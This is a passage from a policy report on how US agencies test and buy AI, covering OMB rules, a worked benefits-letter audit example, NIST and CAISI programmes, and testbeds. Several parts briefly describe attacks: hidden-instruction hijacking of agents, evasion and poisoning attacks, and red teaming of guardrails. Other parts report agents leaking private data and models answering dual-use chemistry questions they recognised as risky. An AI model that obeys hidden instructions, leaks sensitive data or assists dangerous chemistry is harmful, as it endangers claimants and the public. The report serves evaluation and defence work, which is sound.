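An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary. These are real constraints, but OMB also wants the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, which may make it easy for the officer to see a test as an impediment.

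In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) broadened its chief AI officer's power to waive the department's own rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported that the officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. One prohibition that DHS kept bars denying somebody a government benefit solely because of an AI output. Waivers must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions continue to apply. But an agency's own rules can be stricter than OMB's, and the conditions for waiving those stricter rules are much looser. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the waivers have no expiry date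 and that the privacy and civil rights offices don't independently review them.

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer. People who deal with the AI should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. The benefits office, for example, could send letters for a month to a few hundred claimants who agree to take part. The exemption makes sense because an agency can't learn how a tool works in practice without using it, but repeatedly extending a pilot would let the agency keep avoiding the minimum practices.

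If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. It also needs a plan for suspending a tool that complies but performs badly. For the benefits office, the plan has to include caseworkers who can still write 50,000 letters a month without the tool. Keeping enough of them becomes harder as experienced staff leave and their replacements learn only to check drafts.

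### From need to contract

Before the office looks at products, OMB wants it to bring together people the purchase will affect, such as experts in procurement, security, privacy and law. The team lists the likely risks and makes an initial judgement about whether the use will be high-impact, so that the office can tell vendors in the solicitation which documents they will have to supply. OMB then encourages the office to specify the results it wants, such as correct letters within a day, and let vendors propose how to achieve them.

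Vendors next demonstrate their products, where practicable in conditions close to real use and on a network like the agency's. A demonstration with the vendor's own examples shows how the tool performs under favorable conditions. When the office compares formal proposals, it must test the proposed products itself "to the greatest extent practicable", and OMB suggests considering a test environment inside the agency's network.

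For independent evaluations, an agency has to use data it has defined itself. The data should be as similar as possible to what the tool will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Keeping the data from the vendor is hard to reconcile with OMB's M-25-21, which lets an agency that can't see inside a model send its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. The office can avoid this problem by running the cases through its own account and grading the letters itself. The vendor's servers will still process the cases, so the contract's ban on training commercial models with the agency's non-public data matters here too.

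The contract must give the agency enough access and time to repeat its tests, perhaps every quarter. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must watch closely and get results detailed enough to check. OMB also encourages, but doesn't require, a clause under which the vendor must meet a performance standard before it installs a new version, or return to the old one if the new version falls short. An agency that rents a model should insist on such a clause, because otherwise the vendor could replace the model the agency tested with one that hasn't met the standard.

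The rules on unbiased AI add a different kind of check. OMB requires every contract for a large language model to address two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", whatever the agency will use the model for. The vendor has to supply the following:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model's training, risks and benchmark scores, usually called a model card;
- guidance for users;
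- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask the vendor for the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The contract should make these requirements material to payment, so that the agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

Hickok (2026), in the legal website Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is more serious, because the office would learn what the developer found when it tested its own model, probably on questions unrelated to benefits. OMB recognises that neutrality matters less for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. In benefit letters, too, a false statement about somebody's pension is much more likely than a partisan one.

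Agencies are nonetheless putting these rules into their contracts. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers three templates and told them compliance was mandatory, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, citing DefenseScoop. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, had already drafted its own AI clause. FedScoop reported in March that the draft gave the government the right to evaluate a contractor's system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". GSA issued a clause around the start of October. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that people who had commented on the draft were partly relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

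### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

Agencies can do some of their testing on USAi, a secure platform run by GSA where federal staff can try and compare models from several developers before their agency buys one. According to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*, the USAi dashboard shows how a model performs in certain uses and how likely it is to reveal information it shouldn't. Agencies can rerun the evaluations as often as they like. They could then buy the model they chose at close to no cost under discounts GSA had negotiated with developers.

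On 18 March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate AI systems. GSA said CAISI would provide tools and advice for evaluating advanced models, choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and testing "within real federal workflows". The two bodies would also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterward.

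This arrangement makes sense because GSA can run the security tests once for everybody. The benefits office still has to test the letters itself, but a checklist could help it design that test.

Little has been made public so far. When the agreement came out, GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it was evaluating models at the time, what standard it would apply, or whether it would publish the results. By late October 2026, neither body appeared to have published the promised checklists, though NIST had issued more general material, including the "TEVV-Athlon" draft described in the previous section. GSA began charging agencies for USAi in September (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that GSA was presenting the acquisition and testing work it does for agencies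 as part of what they pay for. If agencies are paying for the testing, they have a stronger claim to see how GSA does it.

### A test on 400 past cases

Suppose the benefits office draws 400 past cases at random and has the tool write a letter for each. Two experienced caseworkers check the letters against the case files rather than the letters the office originally sent, because some of those may have been wrong. The office decided beforehand that a serious error is a wrong amount, start date, appeal deadline or decision. The caseworkers find serious errors in 12 letters, or 3%.

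As with any sample, the true rate could be higher or lower. The simple formula for the margin of error works poorly when errors are rare, so the office uses a better one, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of letters and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here the range is (0.0348 ± 0.0174) / 1.0096, or about 1.7% to 5.2%. The office sends 50,000 letters a month, so it should expect roughly 860 to 2,600 seriously wrong ones, with 1,500 as the best estimate. Even the low end would mean misinforming many people about their income. The range assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, which they may not if Congress changes the benefit rules.

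The agency could have caseworkers read the drafts. If they need three minutes for each letter and catch 80% of the serious errors, reading every letter takes 2,500 hours a month and leaves about 300 letters with serious errors (170 to 520, allowing for the uncertainty in the test). Reading a random tenth of the letters takes a tenth of the time but leaves nearly all the errors in place.

Checking only the kind of letter most prone to error may be a better use of caseworkers' time. Suppose 80 of the 400 test letters told claimants that a benefit was ending, and 8 of the 12 errors were in those letters. Caseworkers could limit their checks to letters of that kind, which would make up a fifth of the monthly total.

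| What caseworkers read | Hours a month | Seriously wrong letters still sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1,500 |
| A random tenth of the letters | 250 | 1,380 |
| Letters that end a benefit | 500 | 700 |
| Every letter | 2,500 | 300 |

The selective check prevents about two-thirds as many wrong letters as reading every letter does, and it takes a fifth of the time. But it is based on eight errors, and someone who searches 12 errors for a pattern will often find one by chance. The office should confirm the pattern on new cases before it stops reading the other letters.

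The 80% is also a guess until the office measures it. At an error rate of 3%, a caseworker reads about 32 sound letters for every bad one, so their attention will probably lapse over an afternoon. The office can measure the share of errors they catch by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and removing them before anything goes out. If caseworkers catch 40 of 50, the true share is probably between 67% and 89%. The office should also use ordinary software to compare every date and amount with the case file. This costs almost nothing per letter and is as reliable at the end of the day as at the start, but it won't detect a sentence that misstates the reason for a refusal.

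Whether 3% is good enough to justify buying the tool depends partly on how well people do the same job. Suppose the caseworkers' original letters in the 400 cases contained eight serious errors, or 2%. The tool's error rate would be one point higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.2 points either way, so the tool could also be slightly better. Without the comparison with the existing process in OMB's impact assessment, the office might reject a tool for making errors that its own staff make just as often, or buy one that makes things worse.

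Setting a limit before the test also helps. If the office had decided to accept a rate of at most 2%, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes rates on both sides of the limit. A test of 400 letters could show that the rate is below 2% only if the tool made no more than two serious errors. Testing 1,600 letters would give a more precise answer. With 48 errors (again 3%), the range would be about 2.3% to 4.0%, which is entirely above the limit. Caseworkers might need a few weeks to mark the extra 1,200 letters, a small burden compared with several years of wrong letters.

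If a caseworker takes 12 minutes to write a letter from scratch, the office now spends 10,000 hours a month on letters. With the tool and a full check, it would spend 2,500. Since the office would save three quarters of the time even with somebody reading every draft, it should probably buy the tool only if every draft will be read, at least at first. Skipping the check to save the remaining quarter would be reckless.

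### Monitoring after deployment

A test on past cases shows the office how one version of the tool performs at one time. CAISI's report NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), covers the period after deployment. NIST based it on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 experts, including people from over ten federal agencies.

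The report divides monitoring into six categories, listed in RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*: functionality, operational, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The table's categories are NIST's, and the other two columns show how the benefits office might apply them.

| Category | What the office could log | When it should act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Model version, draft, final letter, errors found in a monthly audit | 23 or more serious errors in 500 audited letters |
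| Operational | Outages, delays, failed links to case files | Letters miss a legal deadline |
| Human factors | Time spent on each draft, planted errors caught | Caseworkers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors |
| Security | Hidden instructions in documents that claimants upload, unusual access | Any confirmed case |
| Compliance | Date of the last impact assessment, notices of model changes | The model changes and nobody has reassessed it |
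| Large-scale impacts | Appeals and complaints by region and type of claimant | Appeals drop sharply in one group while refusals do not |

The figure of 23 comes from the same kind of arithmetic as before. If the error rate stays at 3%, an audit of 500 random letters will find 15 serious errors on average, and 23 or more in only about one month in 30. If the rate doubles to 6%, the audit will trigger the alarm in about nine months out of ten. But if it rises to 4%, which means 500 more wrong letters every month, the audit will trigger the alarm in just over a quarter of months. So the office also needs to look at several months together or audit more letters.

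Even this modest audit runs into several of the obstacles that the workshops and the literature review found. These include, according to the consultancy iason, detecting drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs), collecting reliable ground truth (the correct answers to compare outputs with), and connecting logs spread over several systems. At the benefits office, somebody has to open the file to find out whether a letter was right, which takes as much work for the thousandth letter as for the first. The vendor knows when the model changed, the case system holds the facts, and a call centre hears from the confused claimants. Unless all three record the same letter number, nobody can connect a surge of calls with a model update.

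Feedback between people and the AI is harder to interpret. Suppose the share of drafts that caseworkers correct falls from 6% to 2% over a year. The tool may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading carefully. The agency can tell which by planting errors and conducting a random audit. The report also identifies costs, a lack of expert staff and privacy as obstacles. All three apply here, and privacy is a concern because a complete log of benefit letters contains sensitive facts about many people's health and money.

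Agencies might also delete the evidence they need. In August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies on which AI materials count as federal records, which they must keep. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that staff who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow the retention rules. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts and drafts that do count as records may be "intermediary" ones, which an agency can destroy once it has created the next version. That may be a reasonable way to limit clutter, but an office that keeps only the final letters can't tell later whether the tool or the caseworker made the mistake. The National Archives limited its advice to records law, so the office should set a longer retention period for monitoring, with strict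 limits on who can see the logs.

Each agency still decides how often to repeat the full test. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that GSA had given agencies no specific recommendation, since general guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA understood the particular use. He has a point about the schedule, since an office that sends 50 letters a month needs a different one from an office that sends 50,000. But it seems safe to say that any agency should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the benefit rules change. OMB already requires something close to this. Agencies must schedule reassessments after any significant modification, and OMB counts a change as significant if it makes earlier evaluations misleading.

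The office should also decide in advance who can pause the tool, and whether to respond to a bad audit first by checking every letter, returning to the previous version, or stopping the tool completely. It also has to write to the people who received wrong letters, which it can do only if it has logged which version of the tool wrote each one.

### What agencies do in practice

Evidence on how well agencies follow these procedures is limited and not very encouraging. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. Officials told GAO that their agencies' policies did not require it, so they were not prepared to share lessons through the online repository that OMB had told GSA to build.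 All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

The inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looked more closely at testing and found larger gaps. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, the IRS had 225 uses of AI in December 2025. The inspector general examined five high-impact uses that help the agency choose its work, such as which returns to review. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments done under guidance that predates M-25-21. Only one of the five had records of data quality testing, although staff said they had checked the data for all five.

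The IRS staff may be right, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that the tools work badly. But nobody else can check without records, and M-25-21 requires an agency to stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices, which were due by April 2026. The inspector general recommended better documentation, and the IRS agreed to complete the missing assessments by November, seven months late. The requirement to stop a use has little force if an agency that misses the deadline is only given a new one. The IRS's research office said in July that it was still waiting for the Treasury to explain how to implement the rules.

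It is even harder to tell whether federal testing influences what agencies buy. The Wilson Center found no public record of agencies using CAISI's assessments when they buy or deploy AI, and OMB's rules make it unlikely that one will appear. Agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers, but not test results. OMB says contracts must not stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's test results internally, which leaves room for contracts that forbid wider disclosure. Only executive-branch agencies can use GSA's repository, so a state benefits office that wanted to buy the same letter-writing tool would probably have to find those 12 errors itself.

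## Bringing researchers and agencies together to share practice

Agencies seldom publish their test results, so an office that wants to learn from another's tests has to find the people who ran them. NIST and CAISI bring testers together in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who may join | What members contribute | What it can produce | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations, including foreign ones | Expertise, products, data or models | Draft standards, templates, lists of open problems | Members first, then the public once NIST releases a draft |
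| TRAINS Taskforce | Federal agencies | Experts, laboratories, equipment | Joint tests of dangerous capabilities | National security agencies |
| CRADA with a single partner | A company, university or nonprofit that reaches an agreement with NIST | Private benchmarks, data or software | One benchmark or method | The two partners, and others if they publish |
| International network | Government bodies from ten members | Staff, test designs, knowledge of languages | Shared methods and joint tests | The public, through joint reports |

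### The consortium

A state benefits office would most likely take part through the consortium. Its first version, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, had more than 280 members. According to MeriTalk, they included state and local governments and nonprofits as well as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for the consortium to meet, but NIST took ten months to relaunch it under its present name.

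In the announcement of 29 May 2026, NIST said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. FedScoop saw a continuing trend away from safety. The six task groups bear this out only in part:

- The testing and evaluation group drafts standards for judging whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
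- The annotation group builds a toolkit for NIST's programme on the risks and impacts of AI.
- The measurement methods group ranks the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- BENGAL, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, looks for remedies for misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks, so that analysts can rely on language models.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
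- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares methods of measurement in those fields.

So NIST still studies misinformation with the intelligence agencies, although the White House wanted the word taken out of NIST's risk framework.

Organisations apply to join NIST's AI Consortium by letter, and NIST screens the applicants and admits them first come, first served. Individuals cannot join. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* also require each member's cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to name everyone who will contribute, even briefly. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that if the consortium takes up national security research, NIST alone will decide who joins that work.

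Members may describe the consortium in public only by using a paragraph NIST has written or reposting NIST's own announcements. The paragraph states that NIST doesn't endorse any product, which is understandable because a vendor could otherwise advertise its membership as a seal of approval. But NIST also tells members to submit drafts of op-eds for clearance. That is harder to defend, because a member who thinks a task group is doing poor work would apparently need NIST's permission to say so in a newspaper. NIST had promised on an earlier page that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent" and provide a hub for interested parties, but the matching sentence on its newer application page mentions only the hub.

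Industry influence is also a concern. AI developers can help draft the standards that buyers will later use to judge their products, and first-come selection does nothing to balance them with other members. However, developers have the models and much of the know-how, and a standard written without them might be unusable. The consortium's drafts also go to formal standards bodies, where others can object, but the private sector leads that process too, so companies get a second chance to shape the text. A public record of who argued for what would address much of the concern.

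Outsiders have other ways to contribute. CAISI received about 400 submissions when it asked for advice on the security of AI agents, and it planned online roundtables with the White House science office on what holds back AI in healthcare, finance and education. NIST hoped to turn those discussions into a list of evaluation projects. Answering a question that NIST has already framed gives people less influence than helping to write the draft, but it takes far less time.

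It is too early to judge the new consortium by its output. At the end of July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" in August.

### The twice-yearly meetings

NIST has held enough events to claim it has met the Action Plan's call for twice-yearly meetings on building evaluations, but those events only loosely match what the plan describes.

In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed two public webinars under this item of the plan. The first, on 6 March, covered international AI standards and drew over 1,700 registrations. The second, in April, covered tools for tracing how an AI agent reached a decision, and more than 1,000 people had signed up. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory ran both, and NIST described the series as "overviews and updates" on the laboratory's programme. People can learn a lot from such lectures, but agencies are unlikely to discuss failed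 tests at public events this large.

A workshop on AI incidents on 14 May came closer to an exchange. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, it brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society, and NIST published a report on it that autumn. Participants warned that ordinary security monitoring can miss attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because the system can behave differently the second time. Their suggestions included a common format for incident reports, rehearsals of an agent's failure, and stronger contract terms on when vendors must notify customers. NIST has planned follow-up work, including changes to federal cybersecurity guidance. This is useful to agencies, but it mostly concerns what to do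 after a system fails.

CAISI's meeting in San Diego in December 2025 was on the right subject, automated evaluations, and led to the international network's paper on them. But the guests NIST mentions were foreign institutes, companies and technical organisations. NIST has met the recommendation if the meetings are counted generously. The public record doesn't make clear whether CAISI has twice brought federal agencies and researchers together to compare their tests. Some of that exchange may take place inside TRAINS.

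### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute formed the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024. Its founding members brought facilities that CAISI could not build on $10 million a year. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists ten Department of Energy national laboratories among the founding members, along with the Pentagon's AI office and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

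The taskforce matters most where a good test depends on secret knowledge. For example, anyone who writes a question about nuclear weapons has to know the right answer, and few people outside the weapons laboratories do. Members develop benchmarks together, assess national security risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. They may also join CAISI's tests of commercial models. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

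The findings go to what NIST calls "key partners" in the national security agencies. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed account of what a model knows about nerve agents would help people who want to make them. But the benefits office could use some of what these testers know, such as how they check an automated grader against human experts, and sharing that carries little risk. The Canadian institute's approach to openness would probably suit TRAINS too.

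### DualChem, from agreement to result

A CRADA with a single partner is narrower than the consortium but can lead to a finished product. CAISI's partners include METR, which tests frontier models, the research institutions RAND and CSIS, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The agreements also let CAISI share benchmarks it has improved.

Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute announced their agreement in February 2025. Scale published DualChem, the set of 600 chemistry questions described in the first section, 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale had experience building tests, and the government understood the risks and could bring the right people together.

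Experts then put together questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. A model can refuse many of those by spotting an alarming word, so they are a poor test of harder cases. DualChem has realistic questions that an honest chemist might also ask, about procedures that might produce either a useful material or a dangerous one.

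With 600 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between the best models' 67% and the usual 50% or so is larger than chance would explain. High scores are also a concern, because the chemistry knowledge that helps a materials scientist could help someone make poison.

It is more worrying that the models readily answered questions they had recognised as dual-use. They also often differed from the experts on how serious a question's harmful uses were. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. If that finding holds up, teaching a model to recognise dangerous chemistry won't be enough to fix the problem, because the model also has to act on what it recognises.

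All these figures come from Scale. Keeping the questions secret guards against memorised answers, but also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are sound or the marking is fair. Having CAISI or a foreign institute repeat the tests would therefore be more useful than more scores from Scale.

Sehwag also said Scale wanted to study uplift, the help a model gives a novice beyond what the person already knows. A score on 600 questions is only indirect evidence of uplift. To measure it directly, researchers would have to give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then set both groups the same harmless task, about as hard as a dangerous one.

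Scale has a commercial interest in this work. Fenkell said that the company could "build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. He also said that the analysis and the policy decisions belong to the government. That division of labour is right, but whoever writes the questions has already partly decided what counts as dangerous chemistry. CAISI limited that influence by choosing the field and working alongside Scale's researchers, and it could limit it further by commissioning a rival benchmark from someone else.

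### Testing while the data stay secret

Held-out questions are hard to keep secret once testing starts. Normally, either the evaluator sends them to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, or the developer gives the evaluator its model and risks losing control of it.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for computing on data its owners won't share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on testing AI systems while keeping the data, the model or the benchmark confidential. NIST wants to use the results in voluntary standards and advice, for instance on measuring whether AI makes workers more productive.

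OpenMined's software, PySyft, has already supported a test of this kind outside the agreement. The evaluation group AVERI, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that each side submitted its confidential code and material, and the software managed the approvals and ran the test inside enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that hide their contents even from the machine's owner. The testers never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and Google never saw the prompts or the answers. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried something similar in 2024, but only with public material.

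This is OpenMined's own account. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the testers still had to trust that they were secure, but that seems much better than trusting a promise not to look. For the benefits office, the method could resolve the conflict in OMB's rules about sending evaluation data to a vendor, since the vendor's model could process real case files without the vendor reading them. But the vendor couldn't see the faulty letters either, so it would struggle to fix them or dispute a mark unless the office shared some.

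### The international network and its joint tests

The fourth arrangement began with a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair, according to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*. They have since agreed on the paper on automated evaluations. Joint tests are stronger evidence of cooperation than the paper, because people who run a test together have to agree on the tasks and how to mark them. A sceptic could say that the ten members signed the paper because it commits them to little.

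In February 2025 the network published a test, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the aim as a better, shared way to test across many languages. The work suits a network because few institutes have staff who can tell whether a refusal in Japanese is equivalent to one in Swahili.

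Another exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The testers noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed this up with a joint evaluation. An agent may fail to recognise that a fact is private, misjudge who will read its message, or make something up. The two institutes also warned that automated and human markers may disagree because they can interpret a task and its context differently.

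Such disagreements can change a result substantially. Suppose a claimant has agreed that an agent may tell a landlord whether they receive a benefit, and when the landlord asks, the agent also gives the amount. One marker may call that a leak and another a helpful answer. If markers at two institutes disagree in this way on 10 of the same 100 transcripts, one institute could report a leak rate of 5% and the other 15% for the same model. Institutes that want to compare results therefore have to agree on the marking rules as well as the model and the tasks.

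The United States is missing from both exercises. Australia's list of participants in the first, and the list for the second in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, include every other member of the network, which the United States founded. CAISI has since assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, so it hasn't given up joint testing. But NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that it wanted practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members presumably have their own interests, so CAISI would have a better case for its methods if it tried them alongside the other nine.

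## Building and running a testbed

Two institutes can test the same model on the same tasks with the same scoring rules and still get different results. For example, one might give the agent a full mailbox to work in, while the other gives it three short text files. Running both tests in the same testbed removes that difference.

### Realism against control

A testbed has five parts. For the benefits office's letter-writing tool, they might be:

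- an environment, such as a copy of the case software filled with invented claimants;
- tasks, such as writing 200 letters, some of them from files with contradictory dates;
- instruments, such as logs of which files the tool opened and what it wrote;
- scoring, meaning the rules that turn those records into results;
- containment, meaning the barriers that keep the tool away from real case files and real letterboxes.

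A testbed's instruments, such as its logs, are easy to neglect. If an office tests a tool that drafts letters and logs only the finished letters, it can see that a date is wrong but not whether the tool opened the wrong file or misread the right one.

Building the test environment often takes the most work. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to generate thousands of realistic user files. The number of files matters because an agent with five emails to read will almost certainly open the one with the hidden instructions, while an agent with 5,000 may never open it.

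The main choice in building a testbed is how much control to give up for realism. Real claimants upload blurred photographs and move house halfway through a claim, so a trial with them will turn up problems the designers didn't anticipate. But the office can't repeat the same conditions for a second model. If one model does better in March than another did in February, March may just have been quieter. With invented claimants, the office can give both models identical work, but it will find only the kinds of problem its designers included. NIST's testbeds, and those that other agencies pay for, balance control and realism in quite different ways.

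### Dioptra and attacks on a model

Dioptra, free software from NIST, gives testers a lot of control and measures how much an attack degrades a model's performance. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022) lists three classes of attack from NIST's own taxonomy. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters the model's input to cause a mistake. A poisoning attack corrupts the model's training data, and an oracle attack uses the model's answers to work out what is inside it.

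A tester starts by writing down the likely threats and how the model will be used, then picks the attacks that matter, runs the experiments and chooses measures for the most important risks. NIST's *Why Dioptra* explains that the Dioptra software is modular, so researchers can swap in another dataset, model or evaluation without changing the rest. Dioptra also saves snapshots of what went into each experiment, which helps others repeat it. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* lists developers, buyers and auditors as possible users.

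In an invented example, the benefits office has a model that sorts 94% of scanned documents correctly, but only 61% under an evasion attack. The office retrains the model on altered scans, a common defence, and repeats both tests. The model now sorts 85% of the attacked documents correctly, but only 90% of the ordinary ones.

If attacks make up 1% of documents, the defence lowers the office's overall accuracy by about 3.7 points. It raises accuracy only if more than one document in seven is an attack. But a forged payslip that gets through probably does more harm than a misfiled letter. With attacks at 1%, the defence is worth having if a mistake on an attacked document does at least 17 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The office can use Dioptra to measure the four percentages, but it has to estimate the harm itself and guess how often people will attack it.

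Dioptra's motivating example is an attack on predictive AI, the older kind that classifies or forecasts. NIST released Dioptra as free software in July 2024, and PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, lists a version from February 2026.

A fixed set of attacks makes models easy to compare but is a poor test of how well they resist an attacker who changes tactics. NIST warns in its slides that security benchmarks often overestimate this resistance. CAISI therefore built a separate system that searches for stronger attacks on agents and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. This approach is more realistic, but its results are harder to repeat because each search may find different attacks.

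### The AI Technology Evaluation and unseen data

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which scores models on unseen data. Under NIST's road map (2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a sealed environment and publishes the scores by name, with measures of uncertainty.

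Keeping the data sealed serves the same purpose as keeping the DualChem questions secret, but NIST has no stake in which model wins. Both sides must trust NIST, which holds the data and the models and treats them as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't classified. OpenMined's approach requires less trust but more complex technology.

AITE began with three tests of models that can interpret images. The numbers of items and the measures come from NIST's *AITE Overview*, and the tasks come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*.

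| Field | What the model has to do | Items | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum devices | Give the probabilities that an image shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genetics | Decide whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost |

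The measures reward different things. In the quantum test, suppose the right answer is "two dots". A model that puts 70% on two dots, 20% on one and 10% on none has a mean squared error of (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 3, or about 0.05. Spreading the probability evenly gives an error of 0.22, and putting all of it on a wrong answer gives 0.67. When an image is unclear, a model therefore scores better on average by dividing its probability among the plausible answers than by putting it all on one. This suits a laboratory that can ask an expert about the unclear images.

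For public safety, the detection cost combines missed emergencies and false alarms, and NIST gives them different weights. Imagine a control room that receives 10,000 sets of frames a day, of which ten show a real emergency. Model A misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other sets. Model B misses 20% but raises a false alarm on only 1%. A simple average of the two rates favours Model A, at 7.5% against 10.5%. Each day, Model A would miss one emergency and raise about 500 false alarms, while Model B would miss two and raise about 100. If the staff can check 500 alarms properly, Model A is better. If they ignore some of the alarms, Model B may well save more people. A city that wants to use the leaderboard should look at the two error rates separately.

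AITE is at an early stage. NIST launched it with results from one model, identified in the overview only as "Example Model 1". NIST plans four phases, from a very limited number of new tests to hundreds, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on who takes part. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

Still, a programme like this could help the benefits office a great deal, because the office could submit case files and a letter-writing task and get scores for many models without running the tests itself. It might have to wait, because NIST will at first choose datasets that are easy to add and likely to have a large effect. The office would also have to test the whole system, because AITE tests only the model.

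### ARIA and people as part of the test

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), launched in May 2024, brings people into the testbed. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out three levels of testing:

- Model testing uses a short script of prompts to check whether an application does what its developer claims.
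- Red teaming has people try to break its guardrails, to see how often and under what conditions they fail.
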